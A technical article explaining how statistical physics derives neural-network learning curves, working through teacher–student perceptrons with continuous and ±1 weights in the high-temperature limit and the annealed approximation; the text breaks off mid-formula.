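# Learning curves from statistical physics: the high-temperature limit, the annealed approximation and the replica method

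## Background: learning curves and training as random sampling

A learning curve shows how a trained network's generalization error ε_g depends on the number of training examples. The generalization error is the expected error on a new input from the same distribution as the training inputs. The training error ε_t is the average error on the training examples, and it can be zero while ε_g is still large. Since the late 1980s, physicists have derived learning curves with statistical mechanics, the theory that derives the bulk properties of a gas or a magnet from the random behaviour of its many particles. In these calculations, the network's weights correspond to the particles, and training is a noisy process that ends at a random weight setting.

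In their textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, Engel and Van den Broeck train a perceptron to tell which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. A perceptron is a single unit that multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum. This one has 20 inputs, one for each digit, and should output +1 when the left number is larger. With random weights it is right about half the time. They pick some examples at random, adjust the weights until the perceptron gets all of them right, and count its mistakes on all 2²⁰ (about a million) possible inputs. Averaged over 1000 random training sets, the fraction of mistakes falls steadily from 0.5 as the number of examples grows, and is small after a few hundred.

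That curve has a slow tail because few examples carry any information about the last digits. An example does so only when the leading digits agree. The perceptron learns the weights for the three leading digits of each number first, and with those weights right it already answers correctly on 15/16 of all inputs.

### Typical curves and worst-case bounds

Computer science has its own theory of how many examples a learner needs, due to Vapnik and Chervonenkis. Suppose the learner considers a class of functions with Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension d, a measure of the class's complexity, and picks one that makes the fewest errors on m examples. If the class contains the target function, the generalization error is at most of order d/m, up to logarithmic factors. If it does not, the error exceeds the best achievable in the class by at most order √(d/m), again up to logarithmic factors.

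These bounds hold for every input distribution and every target, so they have to cover the worst case. Haussler, Kearns and colleagues collect cases in which learning curves look quite different from the bounds in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*. Networks trained on handwritten digits sometimes generalize well from fewer examples than they have weights, although the bound gives no information when m is smaller than d. Curves calculated by physicists can drop suddenly at a certain number of examples, or fall as a power of 1/m with an exponent other than 1 or 1/2.

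None of this contradicts the bounds, since a curve may lie far below its upper bound. The digit experiments are also weak evidence, because the usual training algorithm does not search the whole class for the function with the fewest errors. Vapnik conjectured that it reaches only a limited part of the class, with a smaller effective dimension. The calculated curves are stronger evidence, because they include students that do minimise the training error, and their shape still differs from that of the bounds.

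The standard argument gives loose bounds partly because it treats every function with an error above some level ε as if its error were exactly ε, so a function with a much larger error counts as much as one near ε. Haussler and colleagues sort the functions by their actual error instead, which gives much tighter bounds in many cases but requires knowing the input distribution. The physicists' approach has the same requirement. According to Hertz (2002), in a review of the textbook *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, it gives average properties of very large networks with very many examples, whereas other analyses mostly treated worst cases.

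### How physicists came to the problem

Physicists came to neural networks through spin glasses, magnets whose atoms act on each other with random and conflicting forces. John Hopfield's 1982 memory network resembled a spin glass closely enough for the same mathematics to apply. Elizabeth Gardner then treated the network's weights as the variables, rather than fixing them and studying how the neurons behave, and calculated what fraction of all weight settings stores a given number of random patterns. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, trace the key ideas of the framework to Gardner's papers of 1987 and 1988, and Hertz credits Gardner and Bernard Derrida with making hundreds of later studies possible. Mézard (1989), in *The space of interactions in neural networks*, rederived Gardner's result with the cavity method, which avoids the mathematically doubtful replicas used in the original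 derivation.

A network that stores random patterns has nothing to generalize to. In *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990), Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung studied examples that follow a rule, and allowed for noise in the training. They found that ε_g eventually falls as one over the number of examples when the training error varies smoothly with the weights, and that it can jump to zero when the weights are discrete. They presented this work to computer scientists in *Learning Curves in Large Neural Networks* (1991) and described it at length in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). Haussler and colleagues refer readers to the 1993 review by Watkin, Rau and Biehl for a survey of the field at the time.

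Deep learning revived the subject. Biehl (2021), in *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, describes the exchange between physics and computer science as regaining momentum. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, survey a revival that has moved well away from the classical calculations, towards very wide networks and the dynamics of training. Learning curves are still in use, though, and Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, describe them for large teacher–student models. Some of these curves now have rigorous proofs where there used to be only a physicist's calculation.

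### Teacher and student

Calculating a learning curve requires a target whose difficulty can be controlled. The target is usually a second network with fixed weights, called the teacher, which labels the examples. The network being trained, called the student, has to imitate the teacher from the inputs and labels, without access to the teacher's weights.

Biehl's version with two perceptrons is the standard one. An input ξ is a list of N numbers, independent of each other, with mean zero and variance one. The teacher has weights v and the student weights w, and their outputs are

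sign(v·ξ) and sign(w·ξ).

Only the direction of a weight vector affects the sign, so both w and v can be normalized to w·w = v·v = N. The training set consists of P random inputs labeled by the teacher. Because student and teacher have the same form, the student can reproduce the rule exactly by setting w = v. Such a rule is called realizable.

Real inputs have structure that this assumption leaves out. Photographs of cats and dogs, for example, form clusters that provide some information about the classes even before anyone has labelled the pictures. With independent inputs, only the labels contain information about the rule, so Biehl calls the assumption a worst case of sorts. It is a worst case only in that respect, and its main purpose is to make the mathematics tractable.

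What it buys is that one number describes how good a student is. This is the overlap

R = w·v / N,

which is 1 when the student's weights point the same way as the teacher's and 0 when they are at right angles. Each perceptron divides the input space in two by a plane through the origin, and the two disagree exactly on the inputs that fall between the planes. For inputs without a preferred direction, the chance of landing there is the angle between the weight vectors divided by π:

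ε_g = arccos(R) / π.

An overlap of 0 gives an error of 1/2, the same as guessing, and an overlap of 0.9 still gives an error of about 14 per cent. Physicists call a quantity like R an order parameter, meaning one macroscopic number that replaces N microscopic ones. To get the learning curve, we only need to find the value of R that training produces for each P.

### The Gibbs distribution

The outcome of training depends on the algorithm, its settings and the starting point, and a theory that had to follow all of these would not get far. The physicists' way out is to describe the outcome by a probability distribution over weight settings. Let the energy E(w) be the summed training error, which for the perceptron is just the number of training examples that the student gets wrong, E = P ε_t. The Gibbs distribution gives each weight setting the probability

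p(w) = exp(−βE(w)) / Z, with Z = ∫ dμ(w) exp(−βE(w)).

The partition function Z is the sum (for continuous weights, the integral) that makes the probabilities add up to one. The symbol dμ(w) stands for whatever restricts the weights beforehand, here the fixed length. The parameter β is the inverse of the formal temperature, β = 1/T. At β = 0 the training set has no influence and all weight settings are equally likely. As β grows, settings with many errors become less likely, and in the limit β → ∞ only those with the fewest errors remain. T measures how random the training is and, as Horner and Kühn point out, has nothing to do with ambient temperature.

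There are two reasons to choose this distribution. First, certain noisy training procedures, such as gradient descent with added white noise, settle into it if they run for long enough. The second reason comes from information theory. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (Scardecchia, 2025) introduces it as the distribution with the largest entropy for a given average energy, so choosing it assumes nothing about the trained network beyond its average training error. Horner and Kühn count this independence from the training mechanism as a strength of the theory, but whether it is one depends on the training. Huang and Deng note that the noise in ordinary stochastic gradient descent varies with direction and with position in weight space, and so need not lead to a Gibbs distribution.

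At zero temperature and with a realizable rule, the Gibbs distribution is uniform over the version space, the set of all weight settings that get every training example right. *Periodic Readout Induces a First-Order Generalization Transition in a Quantum Perceptron* (2026) uses this form of the framework. It calls a random draw from the version space a Gibbs student, and the share of weight space that remains the Gardner volume. Each new example removes part of this volume. If the teacher is drawn from the same prior distribution that the student starts from, then, given the training set, the teacher has the same distribution as a Gibbs student.

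### How temperature trades errors against numbers

At temperatures above zero, the probability of a given number of training errors depends on both how likely each weight setting is and how many settings make that number of errors. Suppose a student has one weight setting that makes no training errors and 1000 settings that make 5 errors each. Each of the 1000 is less likely than the perfect one by a factor exp(−5β), where β = 1/T. At T = 0.5, the perfect setting has 96 per cent of the probability. At T = 1, the 1000 settings together are more likely than the perfect one, which has only 13 per cent.

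The free energy puts this into one formula. For a group of settings with the same energy E it is

F = E − T S,

where S, the entropy, is the logarithm of the number of settings in the group. The perfect setting has E = 0 and S = ln 1 = 0, so F = 0 at every temperature. The crowd has F = 5 − 6.9 T. The group with the lower free energy is the more probable one, and the two change places at T ≈ 0.72.

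Now make the system ten times larger, so that the crowd makes 50 errors and has 1000¹⁰ = 10³⁰ members. Both terms of the free energy grow tenfold, so the crossing point stays where it was. What changes is how sharp it is:

| Temperature T | Probability of the perfect setting, small system | Ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 96% | practically 100% |
| 0.70 | 56% | 91% |
| 0.75 | 44% | 8% |
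| 1.00 | 13% | 0.0000005% |

In a network with thousands of weights the group with the lowest free energy takes practically all of the probability, and one can forget about the rest. This is what turns an impossible integral over N weights into a small minimisation problem. Write e for the energy per weight and s(e) for the entropy per weight, that is, 1/N times the logarithm of the number (or volume) of settings with that energy. For large N,

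−(1/N) ln Z = minimum over e of [βe − s(e)].

The left side multiplied by T is the free energy per weight of the whole system, F/N, with F = −T ln Z. One can sort the weight settings in the same way by any other macroscopic quantity, and for the perceptron the useful one is the overlap R. Vastly more students are nearly at right angles to the teacher than close to it, so entropy pulls R towards 0 while the training examples pull it towards 1. The learning curve shows how this balance shifts as P grows.

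### Why large networks are predictable

Physicists call the limit of very large N the thermodynamic limit. In this limit P has to grow along with N, at a fixed load α = P/N, the number of examples per weight. If P stayed fixed, a student would have ever more weights to determine from the same few examples and would learn nothing. Seung and colleagues conclude in the 1992 paper that P should generally be proportional to the number of adjustable weights if ε_g is to improve by an amount that does not vanish in the limit. Haussler and colleagues point out that experimenters also describe the number of examples relative to the number of parameters, as about half as many, twice as many or ten times as many.

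At fixed load, chance tends to average out. A student with ε_g = 0.1 will get about 10 of 100 random examples wrong, give or take 3. On 10,000 examples, the scatter in its error rate is only 0.003. The trained network is a harder case because its weights depend on the examples being counted, but two training sets of the same size, drawn independently, still usually lead to almost the same ε_t and ε_g. Quantities with this property are called self-averaging. In Scardecchia's definition, such a quantity lies within some distance δ(N) of its average with probability at least 1 − δ(N), where δ(N) goes to zero as N grows. Its average over training sets is also its typical value, the one that nearly every training set produces. The calculation can then average over all training sets, which is easier than working with a particular one.

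### Why the average must be over ln Z

There are two sources of randomness. The weights fluctuate during training, while the training set is drawn at random once, before training starts, and then stays fixed. Physicists call randomness that is frozen in this way quenched disorder. *Explaining Machine Learning and Memorization with Statistical Mechanics* (2026) treats both the teacher's patterns and the data set as quenched, since neither changes while the student learns. We therefore average first over the weights, with the training set held fixed, and then over training sets.

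The second step averages ln Z over training sets. The mean energy is minus the derivative of ln Z with respect to β, so this average directly yields the average training error. Unlike Z, ln Z also self-averages. It is proportional to N, and small relative changes in it matter little, but they change Z by a large factor because Z is the exponential of ln Z. In a network with 10,000 weights, a shift of 0.01 per weight in ln Z multiplies Z by e¹⁰⁰.

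An average of Z can therefore be dominated by training sets that practically never occur. *Statistical physics of inference* (2015) has an example in which nearly every large system has a free energy of 2 per degree of freedom while the average of Z gives 1. Numbers like the following produce that result. Set β = 1, and let Z be e^(−2N) for almost all training sets but e^(−N) for one set in N. With N = 100, the one exceptional set in a hundred contributes about 10⁴¹ times as much to the average of Z as all the others together. The average of ln Z hardly registers it. The mistake always goes in the same direction, because the logarithm is a concave function:

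⟨ln Z⟩ ≤ ln⟨Z⟩,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over training sets. The free energy from the averaged Z, called the annealed free energy, is never higher than the true, quenched one. It would be the right quantity if the examples changed as fast as the weights do, which in a real training run they don't.

The average of a logarithm is hard to calculate, so researchers use three methods to deal with it. The high-temperature limit makes the noise very strong and the training set correspondingly large, so that each student's energy can be replaced by its average over training sets, P ε_g. The annealed approximation stays at finite temperature and replaces ⟨ln Z⟩ with ln⟨Z⟩, assuming the difference is small. The replica method calculates ⟨Zⁿ⟩ for whole numbers n, which is often feasible, and continues the result to n → 0, where (⟨Zⁿ⟩ − 1)/n tends to ⟨ln Z⟩. Seung and colleagues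 compared all three on perceptrons in 1992 and found the two simpler methods very good for realizable rules but unreliable for unrealizable ones.

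## Deriving a learning curve in the high-temperature limit

The high-temperature limit is the simplest of the three methods, and for a perceptron the whole calculation fits on a page. Physicists often try it first on a new kind of network. Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, for instance, used it to compare activation functions in networks with a hidden layer. The steps are the same for their networks as for the perceptron:

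1. Write the generalization error ε_g as a function of the overlaps between student and teacher.
2. Calculate the entropy s of the students with given overlaps.
3. Combine the two into the free energy, βf = a ε_g − s, where a = βP/N is the scaled load.
4. Find the overlaps at which βf has a minimum.
5. If there are several minima, compare their depths. The deepest one, the global minimum, gives the typical student. The others are metastable states, in which training can get stuck.

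A perceptron has only one overlap, R, so βf is a single curve that one can draw or tabulate. The derivation uses the high-temperature limit only in step 3, where it simplifies the energy term.

### The error as an angle

For inputs without a preferred direction, the angle between the weight vectors gave ε_g = arccos(R)/π. For large N, the formula also holds for other inputs with independent components, such as components that are +1 or −1 with equal probability. The student and teacher output the signs of x = w·ξ/√N and y = v·ξ/√N, respectively. Each is a sum of N independent terms, so for large N, x and y follow a joint Gaussian distribution with mean zero, variance one and covariance w·v/N = R. Inputs with Gaussian components, which have no preferred direction, give exactly the same distribution, so the probability that student and teacher disagree is also the same.

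The weights enter this argument only through R, so the formula holds for both continuous weights and weights restricted to ±1. Near R = 1 the error is approximately √(2(1−R))/π, which is very steep in R. An overlap of 0.99 still leaves an error of 4.5 per cent. This steepness matters a great deal for the ±1 perceptron.

### Counting students at a given overlap

With continuous weights of fixed length, the students form a sphere of radius √N in N dimensions. Put the teacher at the north pole. A student with overlap R has a component R√N along the teacher's direction, and the rest of its weight vector, at right angles to the teacher, has length √N·√(1−R²). All students with this overlap lie on a smaller sphere, the counterpart of a circle of latitude on a globe. Its radius is smaller than the equator's by the factor √(1−R²), and it has N−2 dimensions, so its volume is smaller by (1−R²)^((N−2)/2).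 The logarithm divided by N gives, for large N,

s(R) = ½ ln(1−R²),

apart from a constant that has no effect on where the minimum lies. Even at N = 100, students with an overlap near 0.5 take up less than a millionth of the volume of those near 0.

The same entropy is half the logarithm of the determinant of the matrix of overlaps. For one student and one teacher, this matrix has the entries 1, R, R and 1. Oostwal and colleagues use the determinant because it also applies to networks with many weight vectors.

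Weights of ±1 require counting instead of geometry. To have overlap R, a student must agree with the teacher on N(1+R)/2 weights and disagree on the other N(1−R)/2. The number of ways to choose which weights disagree is a binomial coefficient, and for large N its logarithm per weight is the entropy of mixing:

s(R) = −p ln p − (1−p) ln(1−p),

where p = (1+R)/2 is the fraction of weights on which student and teacher agree.

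With N = 100, there are about 10²⁹ students at R = 0 and 2.4 × 10²³ at R = 0.5. Only 100 students have a single wrong weight, and one has none. The entropy therefore falls from ln 2 at R = 0 to zero at R = 1, whereas the entropy for continuous weights goes to minus infinity as R approaches 1.

### Why the number of examples must grow with the temperature

Suppose the load α = P/N stays fixed while β goes to zero. No student can make more than P training errors, so the training set can change the logarithm of a student's probability by at most βP, or βα per weight. This bound vanishes with β while the entropy does not change, so the student ends up at R = 0 and learns nothing.

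For energy and entropy to remain comparable, P has to grow as fast as β shrinks:

P = aN/β, with a fixed.

At T = 100 and a = 10, the training set has 1000 examples per weight. In *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines*, Biehl, Schlösser and Ahr describe the large training set as compensating for the high temperature.

The size of the training set also makes the calculation easy. Take one student and average its factor exp(−βE) over training sets. The error ε on one example is 1 with probability ε_g and 0 otherwise, and the examples are independent, so

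ln⟨exp(−βE)⟩ = P ln⟨exp(−βε)⟩ = P ln[1 − (1−e^(−β)) ε_g].

For small β this expands into

−βP ε_g + ½β²P ε_g(1−ε_g) − …

and with P = aN/β it becomes

−N [a ε_g − ½βa ε_g(1−ε_g) + …].

The first term no longer contains β on its own. The second term is β(1−ε_g)/2 times the first in magnitude, and each later term has one more power of β. For a student with ε_g = 0.25, the full expression is 31 per cent smaller than the first term at β = 1, 3.7 per cent smaller at β = 0.1 and 0.4 per cent smaller at β = 0.01. *SETOL* (2025), a semi-empirical theory of deep learning, uses the same first-order expansion to get an energy that doesn't depend on β.

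This gives the average of Z, but the learning curve depends on the average of ln Z. For a student chosen in advance, the scatter between training sets is negligible when N is large. But training selects from exponentially many students, favouring those that happen to do well on the particular training set used.

For ±1 weights one can deal with all 2^N candidates at once. Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, quote a standard bound from worst-case learning theory. The probability that any student in the class has a training error more than δ away from its generalization error is at most

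2 · 2^N · exp(−2Pδ²).

Once δ² exceeds ln 2/(2α), this goes to zero as N grows. The threshold for δ is 0.019 with 1000 examples per weight and 0.0019 with 100,000. In the high-temperature limit, α = a/β goes to infinity, so δ can go to zero. Its effect on the free energy, which is at most √(βa ln 2/2) per weight, then goes to zero too.

There are infinitely many continuous students, but they can label P inputs in only finitely many ways. Kinzel (1997), in *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, gives the count, which the Swiss mathematician Ludwig Schläfli had worked out in 1852. It grows slowly enough with P for the same kind of argument to work. Practically every training set therefore leads to the same free energy,

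βf(R) = a ε_g(R) − s(R).

If the labels are coin flips, every student has an expected error of 1/2, so the first-order term is the same for all of them and only the second-order fluctuations make one student better than another. *Techniques of replica symmetry breaking and the storage problem* therefore keeps αβ² fixed in the high-temperature limit, which requires far more examples than keeping αβ fixed. The first-order term already separates good students from bad ones when there is a rule to learn, and the fluctuations vanish in the limit at fixed αβ.

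### One error and one parameter

In this limit the training error equals the generalization error, because the training set is so large that performance on it accurately measures performance on new inputs. Overfitting therefore cannot occur, so one cannot use the limit to study a network that memorizes its examples.

It also means that the student keeps making mistakes on the training set as long as it makes them on new inputs. Although the rule is realizable, the noise keeps the student away from the perfect solution.

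Temperature and the amount of data also no longer have separate effects, because the error depends only on a, the number of examples per weight divided by the temperature. A student trained at T = 10 with 100 examples per weight has the same a as one trained at T = 100 with 1000, so the theory gives both the same error. Doubling the temperature is equivalent to discarding half the examples. In this limit, the formula can describe the benefit of less noisy training on the same training set only as a move along the one learning curve.

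This is somewhat hard to see in the literature because the notation varies. Biehl and Oostwal et al. write α for the scaled load a, while Kinzel writes out the product βα. In the first notation, a "critical α" of 1.69 is a value of βα, not the number of examples per weight.

### Continuous weights: a gradual curve

For the perceptron with continuous weights, the free energy is

βf(R) = (a/π) arccos R − ½ ln(1−R²).

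Its derivative with respect to R is

−a/(π√(1−R²)) + R/(1−R²),

and setting this to zero gives R/√(1−R²) = a/π, or

R = a/√(a²+π²).

There is exactly one solution for each a, and it is a minimum, so step 5 is not needed here. The left side of the condition is the cotangent of the angle between student and teacher, which gives a compact formula for the learning curve:

ε_g = (1/π) arctan(π/a).

| Scaled load a | Overlap R | Error ε_g | 1/a |
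|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | – |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.402 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.320 | 0.500 |
| π | 0.71 | 0.250 | 0.318 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.179 | 0.200 |
| 10 | 0.954 | 0.097 | 0.100 |
| 20 | 0.988 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

The error at first falls linearly, as ε_g ≈ 1/2 − a/π². It reaches half its initial value at a = π, and from about a = 10 onwards the curve is practically 1/a. The error never drops suddenly, and it stays above zero at any finite a.

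The 1/a tail comes from how the energy and entropy terms behave close to the teacher. For small errors, the energy is a ε_g and the entropy is ln ε_g plus a constant. Martin and Mahoney use these forms to explain the power law, since the derivative of ln ε_g − a ε_g vanishes at ε_g = 1/a. The entropy is logarithmic because the volume around the teacher shrinks as ε_g^N. Halving the error therefore reduces the volume by a factor of 2^N, however small the error already is, and only more data can compensate for this.

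In the tail of the learning curve, the number of training errors is constant. The student gets P ε_g examples wrong, and with P = aN/β and ε_g = 1/a this is N/β = NT. The error rate falls as P grows because the same number of errors is spread over more examples. For instance, a perceptron with 1000 weights trained at T = 5 makes about 5000 training errors, whether the training set has 100,000 examples or ten million.

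### Weights of ±1: a jump to the perfect student

Now restrict the weights of both student and teacher to ±1. Physicists call this the Ising perceptron, after the Ising model of a magnet, whose atoms can point only up or down. The formula for ε_g stays as it was. With p = (1+R)/2 again the fraction of weights on which student and teacher agree, the free energy becomes

βf(R) = (a/π) arccos R + p ln p + (1−p) ln(1−p).

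The table gives its value at four scaled loads.

| R | a = 1.5 | a = 1.7 | a = 2.0 | a = 2.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.057 | 0.157 | 0.307 | 0.407 |
| 0.2 | −0.019 | 0.068 | 0.199 | 0.286 |
| 0.4 | −0.057 | 0.016 | 0.127 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | −0.062 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.171 |
| 0.6 | −0.058 | 0.001 | 0.090 | 0.149 |
| 0.7 | −0.043 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 0.134 |
| 0.8 | −0.018 | 0.023 | 0.085 | 0.126 |
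| 0.9 | 0.017 | 0.046 | 0.089 | 0.117 |
| 0.95 | 0.035 | 0.055 | 0.085 | 0.105 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a = 1.5, βf is lowest near R = 0.5, so the typical student gets a third of its inputs wrong. The perfect student at R = 1 is also a minimum, since βf rises as R falls from 1 to 0.95, but it is not the deepest. At a = 1.7 the two minima are almost level, with the one at R = 1 slightly lower. At a = 2.0 the minimum at lower R is only a shallow dip, and at a = 2.2 it has disappeared and βf decreases all the way to R = 1.

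At a ≈ 1.69, the typical error jumps from about 0.30 to exactly zero. This is a first-order transition, like the freezing of water. It is a large-scale version of the earlier example, which compared one perfect weight setting with many imperfect ones. At the transition, about e^(0.51N) students have an error near 0.30. Each is less probable than the perfect student by that same factor, so together they are about as probable as the perfect student.

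Below the transition, restricting the weights to ±1 barely changes the error, which at a = 1 is 0.395 for the ±1 student and 0.402 for the continuous one. Above the transition, the restriction makes a large difference. At a = 1.7 the continuous student still gets 34 per cent of its inputs wrong, while the typical ±1 student gets none wrong.

### Why the perfect student stands alone

Changing one weight of the perfect student lowers the overlap from 1 to 1 − 2/N. Because ε_g is so steep near an overlap of 1, the error rises to about 2/(π√N), and the energy term, multiplied by N, becomes 2a√N/π. With 10,000 weights and a = 1, that is about 64, so each such student is less likely than the perfect one by a factor of about e⁶⁴. There are 10,000 such students, but their number offsets only ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 of the 64, so together they have roughly 10⁻²⁴ of the perfect student's probability.

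So R = 1 is a minimum for every a above zero, however few the examples. Martin and Mahoney make the same point with the small-error entropy, which for ±1 weights is about −(π²/2) ε_g² ln ε_g. Close to the teacher this is much smaller than the energy term a ε_g, so the free energy keeps falling as the error goes to zero. For the continuous perceptron the entropy is instead about ln ε_g, which goes to minus infinity as the error goes to zero, so the error stays above zero at any finite a. Martin and Mahoney conclude that the usual worst-case theory describes the continuous case well but fails to capture the jump in the discrete case even qualitatively.

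The mediocre state survives for a while after it has lost. Sporre, in *Unrealizable Learning in Binary Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, calculates where it ends. At any minimum between 0 and 1 the first derivative of βf vanishes, which means

a/(π√(1−R²)) = artanh R.

The minimum disappears when the second derivative is also zero, which requires a/(π√(1−R²)) = 1/R. Combining the two conditions gives artanh R = 1/R, so R ≈ 0.83 and a ≈ 2.08. Physicists call such an end point a spinodal point. Just before it, the metastable student still has an error of about 19 per cent.

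For a between 1.69 and 2.08, the outcome depends on where training starts. A student with random initial weights begins near R = 0 and reaches the mediocre state first. To reach R = 1 from there, it has to pass through overlaps that are much less probable than either end. At a = 1.7, the highest point in between lies about 0.054 per weight above the mediocre state. With 1000 weights, students at that overlap are some 10²³ times less likely than mediocre ones, so a training process that changes a few weights at a time will practically never get from the mediocre state to R = 1. The theory gives the result of training for an unlimited time, and reaching that result here may take much longer than is practical.

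Kinzel notes that this produces hysteresis, the dependence of a system on its past. If one adds examples gradually, the student can stay mediocre until a ≈ 2.08. If one starts with the perfect student and removes examples, it can stay perfect at values of a far below 1.69, because R = 1 is always a minimum.

### What carries over to lower temperatures

In practice, nobody trains networks at near-infinite temperature with unlimited examples, so the usefulness of these curves depends on which of their features persist at moderate noise. In a 1991 paper, Seung and colleagues compared the simple approximations with simulations of perceptrons learning realizable rules. The approximations agreed with the simulations quantitatively at high temperatures and qualitatively at low ones.

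The power of the decay is the safest result to carry over to lower temperatures. With continuous weights, the perceptron's error still falls as one over the number of examples, because the volume around the teacher shrinks in the same way. The jump to perfect generalization in the perceptron with ±1 weights also persists. Seung and colleagues found this first-order transition at all temperatures, including zero temperature in the replica calculation, where Sporre puts it at 1.24 examples per weight.

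The prefactors do not carry over to low temperature. At zero temperature β is infinite, so a = βα is infinite for any training set, and the formula ε_g ≈ 1/a would give a perfect student after a handful of examples. In reality, a student that gets every training example right can still be far from the teacher when α is small. The formula no longer contains the separate dependence on T, and inserting a finite β at the end does not restore it. For the same reason, dividing the threshold a ≈ 1.69 by β does not give a valid number of examples at low temperature.

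The error in the high-temperature limit at a moderate temperature depends on the network. In *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, Afanah and Rosenow (2026) use the replica method to calculate a critical scaled load of 2π + β(π−2)/2 for a network with a hidden layer. The high-temperature value, 2π, is too low by about 1 per cent at β = 0.1 and 8 per cent at β = 1. The transition is continuous at every temperature, as Oostwal and colleagues had found at high temperature.

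But the type of transition does not always carry over, and there is a counterexample among the simplest perceptrons. Keep the weights at ±1 and let the output be the weighted sum itself instead of its sign, with half the squared difference between student and teacher as the error. Then ε_g = 1 − R, which has no steep part near R = 1. The high-temperature free energy is a(1−R) − s(R), with its minimum at R = tanh a, so

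ε_g = 1 − tanh a ≈ 2e^(−2a) for large a.

This curve is smooth everywhere. Yet Seung and colleagues found that at low temperatures the same perceptron has a first-order transition from poor to good generalization, after which the error decays exponentially. The high-temperature limit correctly predicts the exponential decay but misses the transition. A smooth high-temperature curve is therefore no evidence that learning stays gradual when the noise is low. Checking whether it does requires keeping the terms in β that the limit drops.

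## The annealed approximation at finite temperature

The high-temperature limit misses the jump of the ±1 perceptron with a linear output because it keeps only the first power of β. The annealed approximation keeps all powers of β. It replaces the average of ln Z over training sets with the logarithm of the average of Z, which takes a few lines to calculate for simple perceptrons at any temperature. Only step 3 of the previous section's recipe changes, with a new energy term in place of the term a ε_g. The entropy stays the same because it counts students and does not depend on the examples.

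### The new energy term

When we average Z over training sets, the average can move inside the integral over the weights. The P examples are independent, so each contributes the same factor:

⟨Z⟩ = ∫ dμ(w) ⟨exp(−βE(w))⟩ = ∫ dμ(w) ⟨exp(−βε)⟩^P,

where ε is the error of student w on one random example. The factor depends on w only through the overlap R. Sorting the students by R then gives, for large N,

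βf(R) = −α ln⟨exp(−βε)⟩ − s(R).

The load α and the temperature are now separate parameters, whereas the high-temperature limit contains only their combination a = βα.

For a perceptron that is either right or wrong, the energy term is the expression that the high-temperature limit expands in powers of β, now kept whole:

βf(R) = −α ln[1 − (1−e^(−β)) ε_g(R)] − s(R).

For a perceptron that outputs the weighted sum itself, with half the squared difference as its error, student and teacher differ by a Gaussian variable with variance 2(1−R). A standard Gaussian integral gives ⟨exp(−βε)⟩ = [1+2β(1−R)]^(−1/2), and therefore

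βf(R) = (α/2) ln[1 + 2β(1−R)] − s(R).

*SETOL* takes the same energy term from the 1992 paper by Seung and colleagues and expands the logarithm for small β to recover the high-temperature form, βα(1−R).

In the high-temperature formula, the penalty for a wrong answer grows without limit as β increases, whereas in the annealed approximation β is replaced by 1−e^(−β), which never exceeds 1. Each wrong answer multiplies a student's probability by e^(−β), so once e^(−β) is practically zero, further cooling makes practically no difference. At T = 0 the energy term is −α ln(1−ε_g), and exp(−N times this term) is (1−ε_g)^P, the probability that a student with error ε_g gets all P examples right.

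### What averaging Z assumes

The inequality ⟨ln Z⟩ ≤ ln⟨Z⟩, which makes the annealed free energy a lower bound on the quenched one, is a case of Jensen's inequality. It holds because the graph of the logarithm lies below each of its tangents. The tangent at ⟨Z⟩ gives

ln Z ≤ ln⟨Z⟩ + (Z − ⟨Z⟩)/⟨Z⟩.

Over all training sets, the last term averages to zero. *SETOL* describes the approximation as using Jensen's inequality as though it were an equality.

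Each training set contributes to ⟨Z⟩ in proportion to its own Z, so training sets that many students fit well get more weight than their probability alone would give them. The effect is as if the examples could move to where the student's error on them is low.

The training error shows how strong the effect is. Differentiating the annealed free energy with respect to β and dividing by α gives

ε_t = e^(−β) ε_g / [1 − (1−e^(−β)) ε_g].

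In the annealed approximation, the training error ε_t equals the error rate of a fixed student on random inputs after all but a fraction e^(−β) of the inputs it gets wrong are discarded. At β = 1, a student with generalization error ε_g = 0.25 has ε_t = 0.11. The two errors agree at high temperature, and the training error is zero at T = 0. The annealed approximation can therefore describe a student that does better on its training set than on new inputs, which the high-temperature limit cannot.

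The annealed approximation gives a lower bound on the free energy, but this does not bound the generalization error, which depends on the location of the minimum, not its depth. The linear perceptron with continuous weights is a good test because it can be solved exactly at T = 0 with elementary algebra. When there are fewer examples than weights, the examples give P linear equations for N unknowns. These equations fix the part of the student's weight vector that lies in the space spanned by the inputs and leave the direction of the rest random. The fixed part contributes α to the overlap R and the random part contributes nothing, so R = α and ε_g = 1 − α. Minimising the annealed free energy instead gives R = α/(2−α). At α = 0.5, the annealed error is therefore 0.67, while the true error is 0.50.

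So here the approximation overestimates the generalization error and underestimates the training error. Both happen because it gives extra weight to training sets whose inputs are nearly at right angles to the difference between student and teacher. Such examples are easy to fit because they carry little information about that difference, so the student learns less from them than from typical examples.

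The discrepancy between the annealed and replica calculations disappears when there are more examples than weights. At low temperature both then give ε_g ≈ T/(2(α−1)), whereas the high-temperature limit gives T/(2α). The annealed curve is thus off by up to 0.17 early in learning but correct in the tail.

### How far the curves move

For the ordinary perceptron with continuous weights, it is easiest to minimise over the error itself. With R = cos(πε_g) the entropy is ln sin(πε_g), and the condition for a minimum is

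α(1−e^(−β)) / [1 − (1−e^(−β)) ε_g] = π cot(πε_g).

For small errors the right side is about 1/ε_g, so for large α

ε_g ≈ 1/[(1−e^(−β)) α].

The high-temperature limit gives 1/(βα), which has the same power of α as the annealed result and differs only in the prefactor. Biehl notes that the replica calculation also keeps this power.

For weights of ±1, the perfect student has βf = 0 at every load. The jump comes when the minimum at lower R rises to zero as well, so the critical load is the largest value that

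s(R) / (−ln[1 − (1−e^(−β)) ε_g(R)])

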